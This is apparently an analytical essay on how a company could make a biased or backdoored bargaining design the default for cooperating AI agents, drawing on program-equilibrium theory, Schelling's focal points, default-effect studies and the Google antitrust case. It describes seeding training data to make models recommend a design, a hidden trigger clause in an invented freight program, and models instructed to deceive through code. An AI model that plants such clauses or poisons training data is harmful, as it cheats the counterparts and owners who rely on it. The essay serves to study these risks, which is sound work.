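# Engineered salience and self-serving or backdoored default designs for cooperating AI agents

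## Programs that read each other, and why designers need a common design

AI agents have begun to buy, negotiate, schedule and share resources for particular owners, and they meet agents that other people built. When two agents can inspect each other's code or commitments before they act, they can reach bargains that ordinary players could not trust each other to keep, but only if their designs are compatible. Designers cannot consult every future counterpart, so they tend to settle on whichever design looks like the natural choice, and an actor with enough reach can influence which design that is. *Engineered salience* is the deliberate effort to make one design look like the natural choice. This is often harmless, since somebody has to propose a standard, but it becomes harmful when the proposer also runs its own agents and has written the design to favour them, either openly or in a clause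 that an ordinary reader would miss.

Little research addresses this danger directly. The argument for it combines mathematical results about programs that read each other, experiments on human coordination, the history of cryptographic standards, software security, and tests on AI models. Each supports a different part of the argument. The mathematical results concern when designers need a common design.

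### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
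| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always scores one point more by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz has players choose programs that act for them, rather than choosing actions themselves. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, and each submits a program to make the decision. Tennenholtz took from John von Neumann the observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. This makes possible a *program game*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before acting.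 A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs in which no player can earn more by replacing only their own program.

The simplest *cooperation program*, meaning a program that should cooperate with suitable counterparts without letting others exploit it, compares texts:

```
if the opponent's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player switches to anything else, even a program with one extra space, the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. So the pair is a program equilibrium, and the players cooperate in a single round without reputation or a court to enforce it.

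Tennenholtz went on to prove, more generally, that programs of this type can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. A suitable program could therefore sustain an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only half the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. In his proof, every player submits the same program text, which checks which player it is acting for and then plays that player's part. Two players can thus run identical programs and get unequal payoffs.

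*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls program games a natural model for AI agents that transact with one another, because software can be inspected in a way that people cannot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that the idea also covers institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Language models can already do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

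Full readability is still an idealisation, and reading a program helps only so far as it reveals how the program will behave. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing anything the other side observes, then program equilibria in which players do not randomise over programs produce only outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

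### Designs that tolerate differences

Cooperating only with exact copies is a problem because programmers rarely write them by accident. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if someone in a different community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions defect against each other. A designer could add a list of approved program texts, but somebody would have to work out beforehand which ones to include. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted programs that could determine for themselves which other programs to cooperate with.

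Their basic design, FairBot, ignores how the opponent's code is written and asks what it will do:

```
search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with me
if the search succeeds:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Critch and colleagues call FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express claims about programs if each program is assigned a number. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

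FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches to be circular and fail. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is that whenever the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a statement P, they also prove P itself.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot's search will find the proof and FairBot will cooperate, so P is true. The axioms prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove P, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some pairs that use different axioms.

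A working program cannot search forever, so Critch and colleagues use a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters. Two copies still cooperate once k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this bounded version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. There are far too many candidate proofs to run such a search in practice, so the outcomes come from proofs about the programs rather than from running them.

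FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so passes up a payoff of 4 for one of 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect in the design, and their PrudentBot adds a second test to remove it:

```
if I can prove that the opponent cooperates with me
and I can prove that the opponent defects against
    a program that always defects:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
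```

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, but FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass it. The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms than the first, namely Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. This is because Peano Arithmetic alone cannot prove that a search for one of its own proofs will fail.

The fourth design dispenses with proofs. The ε-grounded FairBot usually runs its opponent and copies the result:

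```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    simulate the opponent playing against me
    and do what it does
```

Without the first line, two such programs would simulate each other without end. With it, the chain of simulations has a chance ε of stopping at each step. If ε is 0.1, the chain runs through nine simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates and every program further out copies it, so the two original programs cooperate too. The design can be exploited slightly. A program that always defects earns 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. As long as ε is at most 2/3, which is the limit in Oesterheld's theorem on this design, this is no better than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

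Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof, since proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, while running the network is easy. But the simple version runs into difficulty with three players, because each program then has two others to simulate, and for small ε the simulations multiply faster than they stop.

### When the choice of design matters

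In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer who picks one of these designs has little reason to worry about meeting another, even though they rest on different ideas about how to establish trust. Oesterheld showed that FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and a further proof-based variant all cooperate with one another, and that every pairing is a program equilibrium. For example, if there were a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, FairBot would find it and cooperate, and the ε-grounded FairBot would then cooperate too, because it copies its opponent. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists and both programs cooperate, just as two FairBots do.

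The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector, which the ε-grounded program does only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version therefore requires proof only that the opponent does so with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with the ε-grounded program when θ is no greater than 1 − ε. The exact-copy program does not reach mutual cooperation with any of the others. It defects because their texts differ from its own, and they defect in return, though the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates by chance.

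Programs whose rules sound cooperative can still fail to cooperate with each other, so intuition about a rule's wording is a poor guide to its behavior. Critch and colleagues describe CUPOD, the mirror image of FairBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The reasoning is the same Löbian argument with the actions swapped. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

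Still, a designer facing the Prisoner's Dilemma has several workable options. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. They used eight programs, all with fully readable code. Every random starting mix ended in complete cooperation. In some runs only FairBot survived, and in most it shared the population with two simpler cooperators. So nobody gains much here from controlling the popular design. A designer who distrusts it can write FairBot instead and still get a payoff of 3 against any of the four compatible programs.

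The reason is that cooperation in this game has one obvious meaning. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with bargaining problems, where several outcomes are good for both sides but the sides rank them differently. In one of the paper's examples, two players must match. Matching on one option gives the players 4 and 1, and matching on the other gives them 2 and 2. The first option has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off player. Two designers could therefore each build an agent on a respectable principle of fairness and find that the agents never agree.

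Letting programs read each other's code does not remove this difficulty. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two people whose AI assistants must schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Suppose each designer thinks the other's program will probably give way to a flat demand, so one submits "always slot 1" and the other submits "always slot 2". Each program can read the other's code, but neither contains an instruction to use it, so the meeting does not happen.

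The same authors propose programs that renegotiate when their first choices clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player does best with a program that secures at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1. Whether a player gets 1 or 3 depends on which rule the two programs share, so a common design benefits its users a good deal and benefits whoever wrote the rule even more.

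### Focal points

People who cannot confer often manage to pick the same option from several acceptable ones. The economist Schelling (1980) explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same side. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails. He also asked where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if no place had been arranged. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the time. Grand Central's only advantage as a meeting place was that each person could expect the other to think of it.

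A *focal point* is an option that people converge on because it stands out, even though other options would work equally well. This quality of standing out is called *salience*. Schelling stressed that an option must be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Salience also depends on who is choosing. A mathematician might go to the centre of gravity of an irregular field, but only when trying to meet another mathematician.

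Focal points remain largely effective when they favour one side. Schelling remarked that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal." In another of his games, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B players, accepting the smaller prize. If everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have received anything. In a third game, two people had to divide $16 that one had lost and the other had found, and they would forfeit it if their claims added up to more. A mediator suggested $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, and all fifteen respondents wrote down exactly those amounts.

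If a suggestion can settle the outcome, whoever makes it has power. Schelling thought that much of what passes for bargaining skill might be arranging matters beforehand so that a favourable outcome looks like the obvious one. His example was the funding of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration. After many proposals for how countries should contribute, the winning formula was a flat 1% of gross national product, which was the simplest rule, used the roundest number available, and was the formula the United States preferred.

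His samples were small and informal, and he called them unscientific. His respondents were also not choosing software, so applying the findings to designers of AI agents is an argument by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a designer choosing a bargaining rule for an agent has to guess what other designers will choose, knowing that they are guessing too.

### Promoters and adopters

An invented case shows how someone might use this. Tarn Haulage, a large freight company, runs hundreds of agents that arrange shared lorry loads with other companies' agents. Each shared load saves €100, which the two agents lose unless they agree on how to divide it. Tarn publishes Halfload, a free, well-documented program for agreeing on the split, and recommends it at trade fairs. Two smaller companies, Osei Foods and Vik Timber, install Halfload in their agents because everyone else seems to use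 it.

Tarn is the *promoter*, the actor that publishes a design, urges others to use it, and also fields its own agents. Osei and Vik are *adopters*, designers who use the promoted design for their own agents. A *tilt* is any feature of Halfload that gives Tarn's agents more than an impartial design would.

Suppose Halfload awards €60 to whichever company supplies the lorry and €40 to the other, and Tarn owns most of the lorries. The rule names no company, and Tarn could defend it on the grounds that lorries wear out. But if the wear on a trip comes to less than the €20 difference, the rule gives Tarn more than an impartial one would. It is then a *self-serving term*, a bias that anyone can see by reading the design. Osei might notice the bias, dislike it and install Halfload anyway, for the same reason that most of Schelling's B players chose heads.

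Now suppose the rule is an even split. The manual describes one routine as a check for garbled messages, but that routine also makes the program accept €30 whenever the other side's load number fits a pattern that only Tarn's agents produce. This is a *hidden clause*, a tilt that an ordinary reader would not find in the design's text or documentation, and the load number is its trigger.

A search of research preprints found no real case of an author deliberately making a shared cooperation program favour the author's own agents. The search would miss cases reported only in the press or unnoticed in commercial products, so the result is better evidence about the state of research than about practice.

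The closest parallel in the theory is CupodTrollBot, a toy program that Duclaux and colleagues wrote to illustrate a difficulty in logic. It defects against CUPOD, which it identifies by its exact text, and cooperates with every other program. Nobody has promoted it as a standard, and its creators gain nothing from the exception. CupodTrollBot checks for CUPOD by searching for a proof, so FairBot must prove that this search found nothing before it can cooperate. Whether FairBot can do so within its own limit on proof length is an open problem, so an exception aimed only at CUPOD also leaves it unknown whether FairBot will cooperate.

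Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments included deliberate deception through code. They had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous version. They told some of the copies to mislead opponents through the presentation or logic of their code when that was to their advantage. Those copies tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints much, but they did not score much higher than the programs they faced. Each copy wrote a program for its own use and did not offer it to the other players as a standard.

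## How publication, tools and default settings make one design the obvious choice

Heads and Grand Central Station already stood out before Schelling asked anyone about them. Halfload is a new program for dividing freight savings, so Tarn Haulage, the company in the invented case, would have to make it stand out. Tarn could publish so widely about Halfload that people and AI models already know of it when they need such a program. It could also give away software with Halfload turned on by default, or get Halfload attached to a protocol that agents use anyway.

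Evidence from programming habits, consumer choice and an antitrust trial shows, with varying strength, that whoever controls one of these routes can influence what others adopt. The claim that someone would use a route to spread a biased design is still an inference.

### Publication and training data

A designer at Osei Foods who needs a routine for splitting shared loads will probably ask a coding model to write one. The model's first suggestion depends heavily on its training data, and anyone can add to the public part of that data. Tarn would add a paper, a tutorial, a code repository with worked examples and some answers on programmers' forums. The companies that train models filter pages mostly by machine and have no obvious reason to throw out a clear tutorial about freight.

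Coding models have strong habits that do not always suit the job. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), eight models wrote the first code for five projects that call for a fast language such as C, C++ or Rust. Python, which is much slower, was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek LLM each used it most for four of the five projects.

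The study suggests that the cause is the large amount of Python in training data. That is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models and did not vary their training data. People who ask for code often want Python, so training on their feedback could produce the same habit. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors program far better, so the effect may have shrunk. Even so, these models kept proposing the familiar option where a better one existed, which a promoter would notice. If that carries over to bargaining programs, a model could usually suggest Halfload even if it isn't the best rule for the companies that receive it.

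Python owes its position to decades of use and an enormous number of documents, which Tarn cannot match. But far fewer documents may be enough for some purposes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on *backdoors*, behaviors that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added malicious documents to the training text. About 250 of these documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and smaller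 stage of training.

One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but that many might not be enough to make a model recommend Halfload. A backdoor usually depends on a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the clean data contain nothing that contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. But "a program to split the savings from a shared lorry" is an ordinary request, so Tarn's answer competes with every other answer on the web. The number of documents needed should therefore depend on how much other people have written about the subject, which the backdoor experiments do not measure.

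By the same reasoning, seeding should work best on new, narrow subjects. Hardly anybody has written about how freight agents should divide €100, so a few hundred competent pages could make up most of a model's training data on the question. Models that search the web before answering would find the same pages again. A later promoter would have to publish much more to get the same advantage as an early one.

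An observer would have trouble telling such a campaign from good practice. A company with a fair design also writes tutorials, answers questions and supplies examples, and programmers complain when it doesn't. Halfload's tutorials and examples help show how it became popular, but they provide very little evidence about whether its design is biased.

### Kits and presets

Tarn has far more control over software it releases itself. A *reference implementation* is a working program that a publisher offers as a model for carrying out a design, and a *development kit* bundles such code with tools for building on it. Halfload's written description might let the companies divide the €100 however they choose, but the kit has to contain some number when Osei installs it. If that number is 60 for whoever supplies the lorry, Osei gets the 60/40 rule unless someone there changes it.

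*When and why defaults influence decisions* pools 58 studies with 73,675 participants and finds that people were more likely to end up with an option when it was the default. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion makes that roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 50% to 77%. Most of the studies found a positive effect, but its size varied a great deal.

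That average is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. Statisticians have argued about how much this bias matters for *nudges*, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as setting a default. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, discusses a large meta-analysis that put the average effect of all nudges at d = 0.43. After correcting for publication bias, one group of critics got an average of about zero. A second group averaged over several statistical models of how the bias might work and got d = 0.04. On the same conversion, that would move 50% to about 52%.

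The 0.04 is an average over every kind of nudge in the larger collection, not the corrected size of default effects. Presets could have a strong effect even if many other kinds of nudge have weak ones. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging* (2026) objects to both reanalyses for treating the average as the main finding. Data Colada goes further and also objects to the original 0.43. It examines several of the pooled studies and argues that an average across such different interventions has no useful meaning. If this is right, it makes sense to look at defaults in settings that resemble the one at issue. The 0.68 is an uncorrected average from a mixed set of studies, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

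Osei's designer should be more likely than the participants in most such studies to notice a costly preset, but also has more reason to keep it. A programmer, unlike a consumer, reads documentation for a living and has an employer's money at stake. But Osei's preset is also a focal point, which a default in, say, a savings plan is not. The designer could easily change 60 to 50, but the new number would be useless if everyone else kept the old one. This discourages changes in addition to whatever inertia the default studies measured.

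Instead of writing the kit itself, a promoter can persuade or pay whoever does to make its design the default. A default setting helped spread Dual EC, the suspect random number generator discussed later. The best evidence of what being the default is worth comes from web search.

### What Google paid to be the default

In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers under contracts that made it the default search engine on their products. This was almost four times its other search-related costs combined. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. About half of all general searches in the United States went through the browsers and devices the contracts covered.

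Google had reason to pay that price, since it projected in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its iPhone searches if Apple replaced it as the default. In a small 2015 study, Google's researchers secretly switched 26 iPhone users to Microsoft's Bing, and 12 did not notice. Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default.

But users will go to some trouble to avoid a default when they know and prefer the alternative. Google's share across all Windows computers was also around 80%, because most people left Edge for a browser that used Google. Halfload's adopters would know much less about the alternatives than Windows users knew about Google. The payments also don't measure the effect of a preset alone, since the contracts kept rivals out and gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

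*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these causes in a field experiment with desktop users in the United States. When the researchers required Google users to choose actively between search engines, Bing's share rose by only an estimated 1.1 percentage points. So most of these people were not using Google simply because changing the setting was a nuisance. Other Google users, whom the researchers paid to try Bing, came to think better of it, and many preferred to keep using it. When the researchers made Bing the default for another group of Google users, many did not switch back, which the researchers interpret as a sign of inattention.

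If remedies for a promoted design follow this pattern, showing Osei a menu with Halfload and four competitors might change very little, because Osei would pick the one it had heard of. Having Osei's agents use another program for a month could change more. But the experiment studied individuals choosing a free service, and a freight company can compare the earnings from two bargaining programs more easily than a person can compare search results.

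In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google's exclusive contracts unlawfully maintained its monopolies in search and search advertising. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share certain search data with competitors but declined to ban all payments for distribution, citing the harm he expected to third parties. He also declined to require choice screens or to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

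The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on December 5, lets Google keep paying to be the default but requires each such contract to end within a year. Google had proposed longer contracts that a partner could leave once a year without a fee. The government answered that Google could make leaving unattractive, for instance by raising its payments each year, and Mehta chose the fixed limit. When a contract expires, the partner has to make a new decision, whereas it may never use a right to leave, much as a user may never change a preset.

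Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that the order's yearly renegotiation applies to both Google's search engine and its AI app. Mehta also barred Google from making a licence for one product, such as Maps, conditional on a partner also distributing its Gemini assistant. He was concerned that Google would repeat in AI what it had done in search. The AI provisions may turn out to matter more for cooperation programs than the search provisions, because an assistant preset on a phone may one day bargain for the phone's owner, using whatever bargaining program its maker chose.

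Neither side has accepted the outcome. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (July 2026) reports that government enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the monopoly ruling itself overturned, arguing that it competed on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (October 2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9. The parties also still dispute what the existing order requires,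 and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the government is demanding more than Mehta intended.

The Google case is good evidence that a default can be worth billions and that a dominant company will pay to hold one. But Google's product was in plain view throughout, and the ruling concerned exclusive contracts rather than a hidden feature of the search engine. The case therefore supports the part of the argument about adoption, but it is not evidence either way about whether a default design is tilted in its maker's favor.

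### Agent protocols

Protocols for AI agents could become similar defaults. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how a model connects to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) specifies how agents exchange tasks and messages. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it in December 2025 to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In September 2025, Google published a protocol for payments, and OpenAI published another with the payments company Stripe. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

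These dates show who started each project, but not who has the deciding vote in late 2026, since membership and voting rules in such bodies can change quickly. Nothing in this history suggests that any of the companies has made a protocol favour its own agents.

Transferring a protocol to a foundation mainly affects who may change the official text. It has less effect on whose kit programmers download or whose examples they copy, so a company that gives up formal control can keep a good deal of influence through its kit and examples. MCP and A2A standardize how agents connect and communicate but leave open how two agents should divide a gain, so neither has a clause that Tarn could simply rewrite in its favour. Tarn could publish a freight extension for A2A, with Halfload as the worked example, and hope that other companies treated the example as part of the standard.

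### Models that choose without conferring

If AI models choose the designs, the focal points that matter are the models' own. Two designers at different companies may each ask a different model, in different words, for a bargaining program. Their agents will be compatible only if the answers agree. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as Schelling's coordination problem with language models as the players. It compares more than 20 open and closed models with one another and with people on tasks that call for coordination, cooperation or competition without communication.

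Such a comparison can show how well models match. To test whether a promoter can change which option they match on, a researcher would have to offer them a choice of bargaining programs and vary what they had read about each. One reason to expect some effect is that developers train different models on overlapping public text, so a single publishing campaign could shift many models in the same direction at once. If people were choosing, Tarn would have to persuade each company separately.

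When two models need to choose the same design, a small increase in how often each proposes it also produces a proportionally larger increase in how often they match. Suppose each model proposes Halfload with probability p, independently of the other. Both propose it with probability p². If p is 0.3, they match on Halfload 9% of the time. If Tarn's tutorials raise p to 0.6, they match on it 36% of the time, so doubling p quadruples the matches. The numbers are invented, and real models would not be fully independent, but the squaring explains why a promoter would want models to suggest its design usually rather than occasionally.

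### When the starting mix decides

A design that gets ahead early might still lose its lead if competition favoured better designs. Simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Duclaux and colleagues show how far such competition can go before it stops. They used *replicator dynamics*, a standard model in which programs meet at random. A program's share of the population, x, changes at the rate x(f − F), where f is the program's average payoff and F is the average payoff of the whole population. Each side got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and its victim lost 1.

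The 1,000 random starting mixes of eight programs all ended in cooperation, but they differed in which programs were left:

| Programs remaining | Runs |
|---|---|
| FairBot, TitForTatBot and an unconditional cooperator | 955 |
| FairBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| FairBot alone | 8 |
| FairBot and an unconditional cooperator | 7 |

TitForTatBot cooperates with exactly those of the eight programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The three survivors all cooperate with one another, so once low payoffs have eliminated the other programs, each survivor earns 2 in every meeting. Then f equals F for each of them and their shares stop changing. FairBot's final share ranged from about 15% to 100%, depending only on the starting mix.

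History did not entirely determine which designs survived. FairBot survived in every run, and the researchers show that it must make up at least one ninth of any fully cooperative equilibrium in this set. Without enough FairBots to punish them, defectors could enter the population and exploit the unconditional cooperators. A design that cooperates unconditionally can therefore stay popular only if enough other agents keep using one that punishes defection.

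The result also depends on which programs are available. The researchers added CupodTrollBot, the toy program with an exception for CUPOD, and a second troll with an exception for FairBot. The second troll defects against FairBot but cooperates with an unconditional defector, so the defector gets 3 points and FairBot gets none. With both trolls present, 97.5% of the starting populations reached full cooperation instead of all of them, and 23 were still in full defection when the simulation ended. Every population cooperated again after the researchers added two more proof-based programs, one of which behaves like FairBot towards the original eight but isn't covered by the second troll's exception. An exception aimed at one design can therefore damage cooperation between others, and adding a second sound design that the exception doesn't cover can restore it.

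These percentages depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length, which determines the outcomes of two pairings in the original set. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. The model is also much simpler than a market. Real designers do not copy each other in proportion to payoffs, and the simulation does not include promotion. Still, the model makes precise the idea that, among equally good designs, an early lead can last indefinitely.

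Such a lead could be worth a lot to Tarn in bargaining, though it is worth nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Osei owns no lorries and must install either Halfload, which gives it €40 of each €100, or a rival program that splits evenly. If its partner uses a different program, the deal fails and both get nothing. Let x be the share of Osei's partners that use Halfload, with the rest using the rival. Osei earns an average of €40x per deal with Halfload and €50(1 − x) with the rival, so Halfload pays better once x exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

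If Halfload split evenly too, the threshold would be 50%. The tilt costs Osei a fifth of its earnings on each load, yet Tarn needs only about six more percentage points of early adoption. Companies that supply the lorries get €60 from Halfload and would switch sooner, at about 45%, which would help push the others past their threshold. A larger tilt is harder to establish openly. If Halfload openly left Osei with €10, the threshold would be about 83%. If a hidden clause had the same effect, Osei would believe it was getting €50 and would switch at 50%. Concealment therefore helps a large tilt spread far more than a small one, which needs little help.

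This arithmetic illustrates how influence over adoption could turn into profit, but it is not based on an observed market. Its weakest assumption is that each agent carries only one rule. Osei could install both programs and use the even split with any partner that supported it. Tarn's early lead would then matter only where the other side insisted on Halfload. Tarn owns most of the lorries and might well insist, but its power over Osei would then come from its size, whether or not the design was well known.

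## Terms that favour their author in plain sight

Tarn could publish every line of Halfload and explain each one truthfully, and the program could still favour Tarn's agents. A program that settles bargains needs a rule for choosing among the possible agreements. Several respectable rules exist, and they often lead to different agreements, so whoever writes the standard can pick the rule that suits its own business.

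### One negotiation, three fair rules

Suppose Tarn and Osei can combine their deliveries in three ways. The table gives each company's gain in hundreds of euros. If they fail to agree, each gets 0, its *no-deal payoff*.

| Plan | Tarn | Osei | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| Z | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 22.5 | **4.5** |

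A rule that maximises the total gain leads to X, and Tarn could defend it by arguing that any other plan wastes money. A rule that maximises the smaller gain leads to Z and protects whichever side does worse. Maximising the *Nash product*, which multiplies the two sides' gains over their no-deal payoffs, leads to Y. Tarn gets more than twice as much from the total-gain rule as from the smaller-gain rule, and either rule fits in one sentence of the manual.

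Osei could read that sentence and still not know whom the rule favours, because maximising the total would help Osei if the large gains usually went to it. Tarn can test each candidate rule on its records of thousands of deals before publishing one, but Osei probably can't run the same test.

The example also assumes that neither company can pay the other. If payments were possible, Tarn could give Osei 3.5 to accept X. Tarn would then have 6.5 and Osei 5.5, and both would do better than under Y or Z. A promoter that chooses the total-gain rule therefore has a reason to leave payments out of the design.

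### The numbers that go into a rule

A cautious adopter might insist on the Nash product because it led to the middle plan, but its result depends on the no-deal payoffs, and the design has to specify how the agents determine them. Suppose Halfload sets Tarn's no-deal payoff at 3 because Tarn could sell the lorry space elsewhere. The products become 7 × 2 = 14 for X, 3 × 4 = 12 for Y and 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 for Z, so the rule selects X. If Halfload instead sets Osei's no-deal payoff at 1.5 and Tarn's at 0, the products are 5, 15 and 15.75, and the rule selects Z. A clause that accepts only documented market prices as evidence of a no-deal payoff would favour Tarn if lorry space has a published price and Osei's alternatives do not, even though it would sound like sensible bookkeeping.

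A time limit can have the same effect. Suppose both companies have alternatives in the morning, worth 3 to Tarn and 1.5 to Osei. The Nash product then selects Y. By evening Osei's alternative has gone because the other hauliers have left, but Tarn can still sell its space. If Halfload calculates the no-deal payoffs when talks close, moving the deadline from noon to evening changes the choice from Y to X and more than doubles Tarn's advantage in the ratio of gains.

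Rules that add or compare gains also need a common unit. Money is one, but agents may bargain over punctuality or priority at a loading dock, which the design must convert into points. Under the smaller-gain rule, halving Tarn's points moves the choice from Z to Y, and dividing them by four moves it to X, because Tarn then appears to be the side that needs protecting. Under the total-gain rule, halving Tarn's points moves the choice from X to Z, which hurts Tarn. Rescaling one side's points doesn't change the choice under the Nash product, because it multiplies every product by the same factor.

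A common remedy is to score each side's best available plan as 1 and scale its other plans proportionally. The total-gain rule then leads to Z. But the result now depends on which plans are on the list, and adding a plan can change it even if nobody wants that plan. Adding a fourth plan worth 0.1 to Tarn and 20 to Osei shrinks Osei's scores for the other three so much that the rule leads back to X.

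Sometimes all these rules leave a tie. In the scheduling game from the first section, slots 1 and 2 have the same sum, the same product and the same smaller payoff. A tie-break such as "take the earlier slot" then decides who gets 3, and it favours the promoter's customers if they tend to prefer mornings. A coin toss that both sides can verify would give each an average of 2.

### How far a tilt can go

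The earlier calculation, in which a 60/40 split could spread once 56% of partners used it, has a simple general form. Suppose Osei gets *a* when both sides use Tarn's design, *b* when both use the design Osei prefers, and nothing when the designs differ. If the chance that its partner uses Tarn's design is *q*, Osei can expect *qa* from installing that design and (1 − *q*)*b* from installing the other. It should accept Tarn's when

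*q* ≥ *b* / (*a* + *b*).

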